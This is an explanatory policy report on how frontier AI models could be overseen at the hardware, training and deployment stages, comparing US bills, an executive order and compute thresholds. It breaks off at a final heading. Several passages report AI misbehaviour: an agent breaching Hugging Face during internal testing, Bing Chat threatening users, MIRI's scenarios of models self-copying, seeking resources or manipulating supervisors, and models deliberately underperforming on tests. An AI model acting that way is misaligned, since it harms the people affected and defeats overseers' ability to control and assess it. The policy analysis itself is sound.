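# Oversight of frontier AI models at the hardware, development and deployment stages

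## What is being overseen, and why in three stages?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. It can write software, answer questions in most fields and carry out tasks on a computer, whereas earlier AI programs usually did one job each. Laws identify frontier models mostly by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train them. Some legislators want public oversight of these models because they fear that one could help someone make a biological weapon, break into computer networks or escape its developer's control. The oversight entity, or overseer, is the public body that would receive reports, test models, grant licenses and issue orders.

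In *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, RAND Corporation policy analyst Smith (2024) divided the making of a frontier model into three stages: acquiring the hardware, training the model and deploying it. Smith argued that the law could impose duties at each stage. Three months later, four US senators used the same division in a proposal that AGORA archived as *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024).

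Oversight of this kind applies to the model itself, wherever people later use it. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute describes the dispute over this choice. Supporters argue that action at training or release can reduce the risk from all later uses. Critics answer that limits on the model hold back useful applications and prevent little harm. The essay leans towards the critics. It argues, using the example of image-based sexual abuse, that harm arises from the whole setting in which people use a model, so the organizations that use AI should assess the risks of each use. The argument seems weaker for the dangers that motivate the three-stage proposals, since a person who wants a model's help with a pathogen will not ask an organization to assess that use first.

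### From chips to weights

To build a frontier model, a developer first needs chips. Pre-training, the first part of training and the one that uses the most computation, takes weeks or months and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts. Some developers own their chips, while others use a compute provider, a company such as Microsoft, Google or Amazon that sells AI chips in bulk or rents out their use. When a developer orders chips or rents their use, there is no model to examine yet, but the provider can see who is paying, for how many chips and for how long. A know-your-customer check requires the provider to establish who a customer is before serving it, as banks do.

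The developer is the company that trains the model. Smith explains that at the start of training, the model is a structure full of random numbers and can do nothing. Software then feeds it billions or trillions of examples and adjusts the numbers when the model makes mistakes. These numbers are the model weights, and by the end of training they hold what the model has learned. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but the result is a file, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model.

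Pre-training produces a base model, which the developer then fine-tunes by training it further on chosen examples, or by rewarding good answers and penalizing bad ones, with tests between rounds. Developers also use fine-tuning to teach a model to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning needs far less computing than pre-training, so other people who get the weights can also fine-tune the model, including to remove the refusals.

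### Internal use, release and theft

Developers start using a model before they sell it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal use as making a system available only within the organization that developed it. Internal use differs from development because the system is already doing work for the organization. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) recounts that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before its public launch. Anthropic used an early version of its Mythos Preview model internally from February 24, 2026, and announced the model on April 7.

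The internal version is often the riskier one. Employees may work with "helpful-only" variants, which comply with any request, and the model may have access to the company's code and be able to launch training runs. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers increasingly use such models to automate AI research, with little outside oversight. Outsiders learn only what the company chooses to disclose. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site, and with new drugs, whose makers must send trial plans to the regulator before testing.

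Deployment means making the model available to people outside the developer. In the usual commercial arrangement, customers pay to use the model through a website or programming interface, while the weights stay on servers the developer controls. Another company, the deployer, may build the service into its own product and decide who uses it and for what. The developer can still watch for abuse, tighten the filters, cut off a customer or withdraw the model. However, engineers elsewhere can copy some of the model's abilities by training a weaker model on its answers, a technique called distillation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that distillation can spread advanced abilities even from models whose weights stay private.

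Open-weight release means publishing the weights for anyone to download. The developer can then no longer limit access, monitor use or roll back the release, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a document by the social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI. A developer that keeps a model closed can still release the weights later, but it cannot withdraw them once people have downloaded them. If it finds a flaw, it can publish a corrected version, but users who want the flaw will keep the old one. In return, researchers anywhere can inspect the model more fully than under any other arrangement and check the developer's claims, though they see less of how people use it. Hospitals or governments can also run the model without sending data abroad.

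Theft of a model's weights has the same result without the benefits. Delaney and colleagues describe how a thief could remove the safety measures by fine-tuning and run the model without the developer's safeguards. A government might arrest the thief but could not be sure it had found every copy.

| Step | Who holds control | What an outsider can observe | What remains reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
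| Supply of chips | Compute provider | Large data centers; the provider also knows its customers | A provider can end a rental; chips it has sold stay with the buyer |
| Training and fine-tuning | Developer | Little beyond the size and length of the computing job | The developer can stop the run, retrain the model or delete the weights |
| Internal use | Developer | What the developer discloses | The developer can withdraw the model, though not damage it has done outside |
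| Paid service | Developer, with deployers | The model's behavior, through users, researchers, journalists and competitors | The developer can restrict or withdraw the service |
| Open-weight release | Everyone with a copy | The weights, but not most uses of them | Nothing |
| Theft of weights | The thief, and anyone who gets a copy from the thief | Nothing, unless the developer notices and reports it | Nothing |

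### The overseer's tools

The mildest tool is notification, in which a developer or compute provider tells the overseer that something is about to happen, such as the start of a large training run. Reporting requires more information, such as what the model can do, which risks the developer found, and what has gone wrong. The *FRONTIER Act*, a July 2026 bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would make developers report "critical safety incidents", which include unauthorized access to model weights even if no harm has followed. With either tool, the overseer depends on the company's own account.

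In an audit, someone else checks that account, usually by comparing what a company does with what it has promised. The FRONTIER Act would assign some of this work to independent verification organizations, private bodies that the government licenses to assess a developer's safety measures.

Pre-deployment evaluations test the model directly for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards before its release. A bad result does not by itself stop the release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a proposal under which CAISI, the testing center in the US Commerce Department, must evaluate models before release but cannot block them. If CAISI misses its deadline, the developer may release the model anyway. The Institute concludes that the requirement would constrain developers only to the extent that CAISI has the capacity to do the tests.

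A license is an official permission that a company must hold before it may act. If CAISI misses its testing deadline, the company may release the model anyway, whereas a company that needs a license must wait until it is granted. The MONITOR Act, one of the newest bills compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), would require this kind of approval before release.

The highest level of oversight is the emergency order, which a government uses to stop or restrict a model because of an imminent danger. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes a bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown and fine a company up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Such an order can override permission that the overseer gave earlier. But it comes late, because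 the overseer must first learn of the danger, and it works only on someone who still controls the model, so it can't shut down a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

Most bills combine several tools. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, lists the main parts of the FRONTIER Act as introduced: transparency, audits, incident reporting, an emergency power and preemption (the displacement of state law by federal law), but no license for release. Preemption affects the strength of every other tool, because a weak federal duty can replace a stronger state one. Some legislators therefore want federal law to be a floor, displacing only state laws that protect less.

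### Why not check only at release?

Smith uses Microsoft and OpenAI to show how licenses could work at all three stages. Microsoft, which supplied the hardware for training ChatGPT, would need a license approving its high-performance data centers for training models. OpenAI would then apply for a development license to train a frontier model in one of those centers, and later for another license to deploy the trained model to customers. This way, the overseer could place each condition on the company able to meet it. For example, Microsoft would be responsible for the security of the building and the machines, and OpenAI for testing during training.

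Smith argues that a single check at release, though simpler, could come too late. If a frontier model is trained on a computing cluster with serious security holes, a rival country could steal it before anyone has applied to deploy it.

A more recent incident gives another reason to oversee development as well as deployment. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The breach began in an internal test with an unreleased model, so a deployment license would not have applied. Even the AI Kill Switch Act, introduced two days after the disclosure, has this gap. Broadband Breakfast reports that the bill covers systems companies offer to third parties and excludes incidents during structured testing.

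Smith also describes designs with fewer licenses. A government could grant a single license before development begins, which the developer would keep only while meeting conditions throughout training and deployment. This would eliminate two applications, but the overseer would have no model to test when deciding whether to grant the license and could judge only the company and its plans.

Alternatively, a government could require a license only for deployment but make it depend on how safely and securely the developer trained the model. This would give a company a reason to take care from the start, but only if it plans to release the model. Delaney and colleagues think developers may become more reluctant to release models that speed up AI research, because these would help their competitors. Retroactive conditions also don't help once the weights have been stolen, because the thief still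 has the model even if the overseer refuses the license. Smith does not choose between the designs, but he holds that any of them must cover all three stages in some form.

### Where the stages overlap

The three stages describe who can be held responsible for what better than they describe the order of events. Kwon and Casper trace the idea that the stages happen in sequence to the regulation of ordinary products, which a company develops and then sells, and for which legal duties begin with the sale. But a frontier model may be writing code for its developer while the developer is still training it.

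Differing legal meanings of "deploy" add to the difficulty. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examined more than 20 legal texts and found that in most of them the word could cover more than public or commercial release. The FRONTIER Act defines it narrowly, as making a model available to a third party. A separate requirement covers internal use: large developers must publish how they decide whether to use a model internally.

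Developers also keep fine-tuning models after release, and the FRONTIER Act counts the computing used for this towards the model's total. The Act treats some later changes as "substantial modifications", including letting customers fine-tune the model and releasing its weights. A developer would have to publish a new transparency report before or when deploying a model with such a change, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Under a draft statute by Dean W. Ball, anyone who fine-tunes an existing model becomes the developer of the new version, so an open-weight release could create many developers unknown to any overseer.

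Finally, hardware still matters after training, because models need chips to run. Heim and colleagues argued that compute providers can secure systems, keep records, verify claims and enforce rules on a government's behalf, and *Beyond Training* (2026) extends this argument to models in use. This could give an overseer some control even over open-weight models. Tse and colleagues note that the largest of these need substantial computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune, which restricts their misuse mainly to well-resourced groups. A group without its own chips has to rent them. But the know-your-customer check is harder once a model is in use. A training run involves a large, identifiable customer and a long job, whereas a model in use receives a very large number of small requests, many of them from other programs, and monitoring each one would intrude on users' privacy.

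## What did the first proposals ask for at each stage?

In 2023, researchers, two senators and the White House each proposed requirements for some of the three stages. In April 2024, Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King combined such requirements in one framework, which they turned into a bill that December. The framework cites only one earlier source, President Biden's executive order of October 2023, but most of its other parts had already been proposed.

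### The ideas of 2023

*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a paper by Anderljung and colleagues, gave three reasons why frontier models are hard to regulate: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse of a deployed model, and a model's abilities are hard to keep from spreading. The paper concluded that regulators need, at a minimum, standards for developers, registration and reporting duties that let them see what developers are doing, and some means of enforcing the standards during both development and deployment. It considered licensing as one means of enforcement.

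The same month, *Response to OSTP "National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence Request for Information"* (Fist, Depp and Withers, 2023) made proposals for the hardware stage. It called on the government to track data centers able to train frontier models efficiently, set minimum cybersecurity standards for them, and require know-your-customer checks on anyone using large amounts of computing. It argued, as Smith later did, that safeguards have to start well before release. Computing is also a practical basis for regulation because a developer knows in advance roughly how much computation a training run will use, whereas nobody can reliably predict which dangerous abilities will result.

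U.S. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed licensing AI developers in September 2023. Their one-page outline, AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), would require companies to register with an independent oversight body if they develop "sophisticated general-purpose" models such as GPT-4 or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To get a license, a developer would need programs for managing risk, testing models before deployment, governing data and reporting harmful incidents. The oversight body could audit the developer.

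This license is granted to a company based on how it operates, whereas the license the four senators later proposed was for releasing a particular model. Blumenthal and Hawley's proposal was also much broader. They wanted protections for children, labels on deepfakes, and a right for people to sue AI companies over privacy and civil rights violations. For hardware, they proposed only export controls and similar restrictions aimed at China, Russia and other adversaries. Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed legislative proposal by the end of the year, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023).

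### Executive Order 14110 and its reporting rules

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023, and it appeared in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). It went further than the proposals in one respect, by directing the Commerce Department to impose duties within 90 days.

Those duties applied to developers of "dual-use foundation models", which are general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples were models that could help non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception. Developers had to tell the government about current and planned training, who held the model weights, how they protected the weights, and the results of red-teaming,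 which means testing a system by attacking it or trying to make it misbehave.

Until Commerce wrote its own technical definitions, the order set these thresholds:

- For most models, reporting began at more than 10^26 operations of training compute.
- For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, it began at 10^23 operations, a thousandth of that.
- For computing clusters, it began at a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, with the machines in one data center and linked by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second.

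A cluster exactly at the reporting threshold, running at its theoretical maximum, would reach the general-model threshold of 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about twelve days. Real clusters run below their maximum, so training would take longer. Still, anyone able to train a covered model in a few weeks would probably have a cluster the government already knew about.

At the hardware stage, anyone who acquired, built or possessed such a cluster had to report its location and computing power. The order also told Commerce to propose rules requiring US cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that could be useful for cyberattacks. Foreign companies reselling US cloud services would have to verify their customers' identities. These cloud provisions relied on emergency powers against foreign hackers, which helps explain why they left out American customers.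 The order's reporting section did not require a license or give the government power to stop a training run or a release.

Commerce first collected the information through a mandatory survey, sent on January 26, 2024, to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. In September its Bureau of Industry and Security, which also administers export controls, proposed a permanent rule in the Federal Register (2024). Four times a year, companies would report any training run above 10^26 operations and any large cluster they planned for the next six months. The Bureau would then send questions about security, testing and ownership of the weights, which the company would have 30 days to answer. A company that stopped such activities would have to confirm this for seven quarters.

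The proposal changed the definition of a cluster by raising the network speed to 300 gigabits per second and dropping the requirement that the machines be in a single data center. It left biological models to a separate survey. The Bureau expected the rule to affect between zero and 15 companies, all of them well-resourced, and estimated the total paperwork at 5,000 hours a year. At the time, the model threshold was higher than the training compute of "all or virtually all models in use".

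In *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements*, a response for the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, Chaudhry (2024) pointed out that at the hardware stage only a cluster's owner would report it, so the Bureau would have no other information to check the report against. He therefore recommended a national registry of large collections of chips, reports from chipmakers on large sales, and customer checks on American as well as foreign buyers. He also considered quarterly reports too slow for unforeseen abilities, which he wanted companies to disclose within a week of discovering them.

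The rule seems never to have become final. President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, through Executive Order 14148, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. This removed the instruction the rule was meant to carry out but left in place the Defense Production Act, the law Commerce had used to demand the information. Some developers had already answered the government's questions at least once, in the January 2024 survey.

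### The senators' framework of April 2024

Romney and Moran are Republicans, Reed is a Democrat and King is an independent. They sent their framework to the leaders of the Senate's working group on AI, and asked the public for comments by May 17. According to Senator Jack Reed's announcement, *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, it was the first congressional framework to deal only with extreme risks. Romney described the framework as a starting point for discussion. It is short and leaves many details to Congress.

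It covers only biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear risks. It leaves out most of the harms Blumenthal and Hawley had tried to address, such as privacy violations and election interference.

A model counts as a frontier model only if it meets two conditions. Its training must use more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in the executive order, which the overseer would reevaluate regularly. The model must also be either broadly capable and general-purpose, or intended for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development. A specialized biology model trained with 10^24 operations would therefore fall outside the framework, although the executive order would have covered it if its training data were mainly biological sequences. The senators seem to have accepted this gap to confine the framework to a few very large models, which they described as "still yet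 to be developed".

**Hardware.** Companies that sell or rent out large amounts of computing hardware for AI development would report large acquisitions or uses to the overseer. They would also have to know and vet their customers, "particularly with respect to foreign persons". "Particularly" means that the companies would have to check American customers too, which the order's cloud provisions would not require. The framework puts the reporting duty on the seller, who has less reason than the buyer to hide a secret training project. It does not give the overseer power to block a sale, and it does not require a license for data centers, whereas Smith's three-license design does.

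**Development.** Developers would notify the overseer when they were developing a frontier model and again before they began training runs. They would have to build in safeguards against the four risks and meet cybersecurity standards to keep the model from being stolen or leaked. The overseer "could" also require reports on both. The framework does not mention any power to delay or stop a training run. If the overseer thought a developer's security was poor, it could enforce the standards or wait until the developer applied to release the model.

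**Deployment.** Before release, the developer would undergo an evaluation and obtain a license from the overseer. The license's tier would determine how widely the developer could share the model. A low-risk model could qualify for open-weight release, while the developer of a riskier one could offer it only to vetted customers or for limited public use.

The tiers make sense because the same safeguard can be adequate for one kind of release and useless for another. Suppose a model could explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous, but its developer has trained it to refuse such requests. If vetted customers used the model on the developer's servers, it would refuse these requests, and the developer could watch for attempts to get around the refusal. Someone who downloaded the weights could remove the refusal by fine-tuning. An overseer could reasonably license the first arrangement and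 not the second. If the overseer could only grant or deny a single license, it would have to choose between keeping the model from everyone and letting anyone download it.

The framework leaves other matters open, including penalties, deadlines and who would conduct the evaluation. It lists four possible oversight entities: an interagency body, the Commerce Department, the Energy Department or a new agency. It also does not specify whether a developer needs a license to use a model internally, though the word "release" suggests that internal use does not require one.

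### From the framework to a bill

The four senators and Senator Maggie Hassan introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* on December 19, 2024. MeriTalk's *Senate Bill Seeks to Create AI Safety Review Office in Commerce* reported that the senators had based it on their framework. However, the bill changed the framework's proposals for every stage, mostly by weakening them.

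The bill would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department and added radiological risks to the original four. It kept both parts of the definition of a covered model and also required the model to be "accessible to users in the United States". This condition was probably meant to bring in foreign models. Read literally, though, it would exclude a model still in training, which no user can reach yet, and so it fits badly with the duties during development.

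At the hardware stage, owners of data centers that met the executive order's threshold of 10^20 operations per second would have told the Office where each one was and who owned it. Cloud companies and sellers of advanced chips would have followed know-your-customer standards, but only for foreign customers. They would have collected the customer's name and internet address, the place of use and the real owners behind the purchase. The proposal also dropped the framework's routine reports on large purchases, so sellers would have reported only customers or transactions that might threaten national security.

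At the development stage, the Office would have set mandatory standards for red-teaming and other ways of reducing risk during training, including the choice of training data. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would have developed or identified standards for protecting model weights. Developers would have reported how they followed both sets of standards. But the bill did not require developers to notify the government before training, so the Office might have learned of a new model only when its developer wanted to release it.

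The largest change came at deployment, where a power to prohibit replaced the license. The procedure would have worked as follows:

1. The Office designs an evaluation and a standard way of judging the results. It measures the model's danger against a baseline, which is what a person could do without access to any covered frontier model.
2. The developer runs the evaluation itself and sends the Office the results, together with written notice that it wants to deploy the model.
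3. The Office may begin a review, which it must finish within 90 days of accepting the notice. It can ask for more material.
4. If it finds that the developer has not reduced the risks enough, it may prohibit deployment. It must notify the developer within five days of completing the review and explain the decision.
5. The developer can ask for another review or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, each with a 90-day limit.

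Senator Angus King's *King, Colleagues Introduce Bipartisan Preserving American Dominance in AI Act* compared this with the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which examines foreign investments for threats to national security. The approach differs from licensing because the Office would have had to act to stop a release. The Office could have chosen not to review a model, and the bill did not expressly require a developer to wait for a review to finish, although later regulations could have set timelines. The bill also dropped the tiers, so it gave the Office no explicit power to allow a paid service while forbidding open-weight release of the same model.

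Under the bill, anyone who knowingly deployed a prohibited model could go to prison for up to ten years, and breaking any of the bill's rules could cost up to $1 million a day. These penalties would make the prohibition effective only if the Office had the staff to review the model and reach a decision in time.

| | Executive Order 14110 | Senators' framework | December 2024 bill |
|---|---|---|---|
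| **Hardware** | Cluster owners report; planned rules for cloud companies with foreign customers | Sellers and renters report large deals and vet all customers | Data center owners report; sellers and cloud companies check foreign customers |
| **Development** | Reports on planned training, security and test results | Notice before training, safeguards, cybersecurity | Mandatory testing and security standards, no notice before training |
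| **Deployment** | Reports only | Evaluation and tiered license | Developer's own evaluation, possible review and prohibition |

The bill went to the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation and got no further. FYI's *Preserving American Dominance in AI Act*, a page in a tracker of science legislation, lists the bill's introduction as the only action. The senators introduced it about two weeks before that Congress ended, and unfinished bills lapse with the Congress. AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) classifies it as defunct. Because the bill had so little time, we can infer almost nothing from its failure about how much support it would have had.

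### Did the framework overlook loss of control?

The main criticism of the framework at the time came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of AI smarter than humans. In a May 2024 letter to Romney's office, MIRI (2024) called the framework "an excellent first step" but objected that it dealt only with people misusing a model. A model might also cause a catastrophe by acting in ways that neither its developer nor its user wanted.

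MIRI based its argument on the fact that developers understand little of what happens inside their models and so can't predict how the models will behave in new situations. Its example was Microsoft's Bing Chat, which threatened users in 2023 although Microsoft never intended it to. The harm was minor, but MIRI expected it to grow as models became more capable and independent. A model might launch a cyberattack to get more resources, copy its own weights to another computer or manipulate the people supervising it, possibilities that OpenAI and Anthropic had already promised to monitor. All of this could happen during training or internal use, so MIRI wanted tests for such behavior from the training stage onward.

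The framework's wording mostly supports the criticism. Its opening refers to extreme risks "including" the four, which might leave room for others, but its operative parts cover only those four. Developers must guard against "the four extreme risks", and the evaluation before release "would only consider" safeguards against them. If an evaluator found that a model deceived its supervisors but had sufficient safeguards against the four risks, the overseer would have no grounds to refuse a license.

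The gap is smaller for cyberattacks, one of the framework's four risks, because the framework does not require the attacker to be a person. It would cover a model that broke into computers on its own initiative. The security standards might also help keep a model from copying itself, although the senators wrote them to prevent theft and leaks. MIRI agreed that ordinary security would help at first. But the framework requires no evaluation before the developer applies for release, so a license review would have come too late to prevent the Hugging Face breach.

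The senators could have included loss of control without inventing a new category. The executive order from which they took the 10^26 threshold already named evasion of human control as a danger, and asked developers for test results on whether a model could replicate itself. A short list of risks keeps the overseer from blocking a model over, say, its political opinions, and adding a fifth risk would have preserved that limit. The harder problem is measuring the risk. MIRI acknowledged that tests for misuse can focus on particular dangerous tasks, whereas a test for autonomy has to establish everything the model can do, which researchers did not know how to do reliably.

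MIRI also made recommendations relevant to misuse. It wanted outside audits, because developers should not assess their own models. It said the overseer should judge a model meant for open-weight release as if it had no safety fine-tuning. It also wanted the compute threshold to fall over time, because it estimated that the computation needed for a given level of ability halves about every eight months. At that rate, an ability that took 10^26 operations in 2024 would take about an eighth as many two years later.

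The December bill did not resolve the main objection. Its definition of red-teaming includes "unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors", but only in relation to chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks, and it bars the Office from requiring evaluations for anything else. As in the framework, other dangers could be considered only in studies for Congress, the first of which would have been due up to three years after the bill became law. The text therefore only partly supports *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks*, MacKenzie's statement for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, which described the bill as a safeguard against both "misuse and misalignment", where misalignment means that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend.

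## Which models and companies should be covered?

The senators' framework and the bill that followed it both left out any model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, regardless of its abilities. An overseer could instead test models and cover those with dangerous abilities, or cover every model made by a company above a certain size. The methods differ in what an overseer learns from them and how early.

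| Method | What the overseer learns | When | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Roughly how capable a model may be | Before training starts | The compute provider |
| Measured capability | What the model managed to do in tests | During training at the earliest | Testers with access to the model |
| Company size | Who can afford to build a frontier model | At any time | Accountants and auditors |

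Only training compute gives regulators an early estimate of how dangerous a particular model might be. They cannot test a model before it is trained, and they cannot tell from a company's accounts which of its projects will produce a dangerous model.

### Estimating training compute

A developer can estimate the compute of a planned run from the size of the model and the amount of data. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per weight (a multiplication and an addition) to get the model's prediction, and about four more to work out how each weight should change. This gives a common approximation:

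training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

Training a model with 500 billion weights on 20 trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10^25 operations. Training it on 35 trillion tokens would take just over 10^26. Some models use only part of their weights for each token, and for these only the active weights count toward the total.

The overseer can check this figure against the hardware. A cluster with a peak of 10^20 operations per second, the reporting level in the December 2024 bill in the U.S. Congress, would need 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days, to perform 10^26 operations at full speed. But chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so a training run might achieve only 40% of the peak and take about 29 days. A customer who rents this cluster for a week can't have done a whole 10^26-operation run on it, but might have done part of the run elsewhere.

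Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, count outside verification among the main advantages of using compute to decide which models to cover. A cloud provider can confirm how much computing a customer used without seeing the customer's data or model design. Training costs also rise with compute, so a high threshold spares universities and small companies. Under optimistic price assumptions, they estimate that renting chips for a training run of 10^26 operations would cost about $70 million, excluding staff and experiments.

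### Better models from less computing

For years, each new generation of OpenAI's GPT models used roughly a hundred times as much training compute as the one before. If GPT-5 had followed the pattern, it would have needed about 10^27 operations for pre-training, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* Instead, Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, estimates in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5, its immediate predecessor.

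The explanation is post-training, which covers everything a developer does to a model after pre-training. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to use much more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, to produce "reasoning models" that work through a problem before answering. Epoch AI estimates that this let developers reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training. In its illustration, a developer that spends $2 million on post-training could use the new methods to cut pre-training from $200 million to $20 million without losing performance. The numbers are rough and depend on the task, but a tenfold reduction would take a model from 10^26 training operations to 10^25, the threshold in the EU's AI Act.

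Epoch AI expected the drop in training compute to be temporary. Expanding post-training took little extra compute because it started so small, but once it takes up a large share of the compute budget, further progress again requires more total compute. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. There seem to be no public compute estimates for the leading closed models of 2026, so outsiders can't check whether the old trend has returned. An overseer could require developers to provide the figures, but journalists and researchers couldn't tell if a company had wrongly left a model out.

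The largest models are not always the most capable. Epoch AI notes that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute, while the compute used in the largest runs was growing about fivefold a year. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth was one of the larger models, but it did not clearly beat its competitors.

Small versions of leading models are a more serious problem for the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) give the example of OpenAI's o3-mini in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper. o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding a few months after o1 came out, and it was very probably trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Distillation has a similar effect because the large model's training compute does not count towards the small model's total.

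What a model can do also depends on how much compute it uses when it runs. A reasoning model does better on many tasks when it can reason for longer, and a company can run hundreds of copies of a small model, each working on part of a larger task. Training compute doesn't include the compute used in either case. A model that is harmless in a chat service that gives it little compute might therefore be dangerous on a large cluster.

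Lawmakers also have to decide which computing to count. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the total. That reason is now weaker. By 2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan were citing industry estimates of 10 to 20% for post-training, and many observers expected the share to rise. The FRONTIER Act, a July 2026 bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Lawmakers would still have to decide whether to count the operations lost when a run fails halfway and the developer restarts it from a saved copy, the computing one model uses to write training data for another, and the computing a model uses to keep learning while customers use it. A law could settle all of these questions, but two states might settle them differently, and then the same model could be covered in one and exempt in the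 other.

### Too many models above the line

A fixed threshold can also end up covering too many models. In April 2025, about 30 publicly available models had used more than 10^25 operations, and two had used more than 10^26. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecast that month that by the end of 2028 there would be 165 models above 10^25 (90% range 103 to 306) and 81 above 10^26 (90% range 45 to 148).

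The forecast assumes that the total computing used for AI will grow about fourfold a year, that 30 to 40% of it will go to training released models, and that this share will be divided among models of different sizes in the same proportions as from 2017 to 2023. GPT-5 casts some doubt on the last assumption, because it shows that a leading developer may choose a smaller training run. The forecast also includes models that companies might never offer in the US or Europe, and it leaves out modified versions made by other companies. However, it would have to be too high by a large factor for a threshold of 10^26 to cover only a handful of models in 2028.

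Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* concludes that abilities appearing at the frontier will probably be widely available in under a year, including in open models that run on a personal computer. Many models above a fixed threshold of 10^26 operations may therefore soon be no more dangerous than what people can already download. An overseer who still had to examine all of them would have less time for the newest ones. Any dangerous ability that appeared at the frontier could also soon turn up in models below the threshold.

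### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler accept much of this criticism. They call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk, because more compute only tends to improve a model's predictions, and better predictions only tend to bring greater abilities. The harm from those abilities also depends on who uses them and how well society can defend itself.

They reply that a first filter can be crude if what follows it is more precise. A developer whose model crosses the threshold should have to notify the overseer and test the model. The test results should then determine which safeguards the model needs, and if it turns out to be harmless, the developer should be allowed to drop any precautions it took in the meantime. They compare this to how the US Environmental Protection Agency assesses ecological risks. The agency first checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and studies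 it in depth only if it does. The senators' framework has roughly this design, with a compute threshold and then an evaluation.

This seems a good answer to the complaint that the threshold covers too many models, as long as the first duties are easy to meet. The developer of a harmless model would lose some time on notices and tests. It is a weaker answer to the problem of o3-mini, because a model below the threshold never undergoes the tests that could show it is dangerous. Heim and Koessler suggest combining compute with other measures, such as the number of users, but nobody knows before release how many users a model will have.

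### Testing for dangerous abilities

Coverage could depend on a capability threshold, which would apply once tests showed that a model could do some specified dangerous thing, such as giving people much more help in making a biological agent than an internet search would. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo based on a meeting of experts convened at Oxford, reports that most AI risk management already relies on capability tests. Running these tests is simpler than estimating how likely a harm is and how bad it would be.

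A test result is only a lower bound on what a model can do. If a model fails, the testers may have asked in the wrong way or given up too soon. Models also have "jagged" abilities, so one that fails an easy task may still succeed at a harder and more dangerous one. Heim and Koessler add that a company can choose favorable tests or train a model to do badly on them, and that a model might deliberately underperform.

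Ball and Ramakrishnan raise a further problem with incentives. If finding a dangerous ability brought a developer under regulation, developers that wanted to avoid regulation would have a reason not to look for one. The public relies heavily on developers to learn about these risks, so it would lose information when it needed it. This objection to using capability as the trigger is much weaker if developers must already run the tests because of their compute use or size.

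Caputo and colleagues would classify each system repeatedly, starting before pre-training with an estimate of its abilities and continuing after deployment. This solves the timing problem in principle, but the first classification would probably rest largely on training compute, because forecasts of particular abilities are still unreliable.

"Effective compute" is an attempt to combine the two measures by adjusting training compute for better algorithms. If a new method trains an equally good model with a quarter of the operations, each operation counts as four. Heim and Koessler advised regulators against using it for now. Researchers don't agree on which performance test to use for the comparison, and the figure could reveal a company's technical progress to its competitors.

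### Regulating the company

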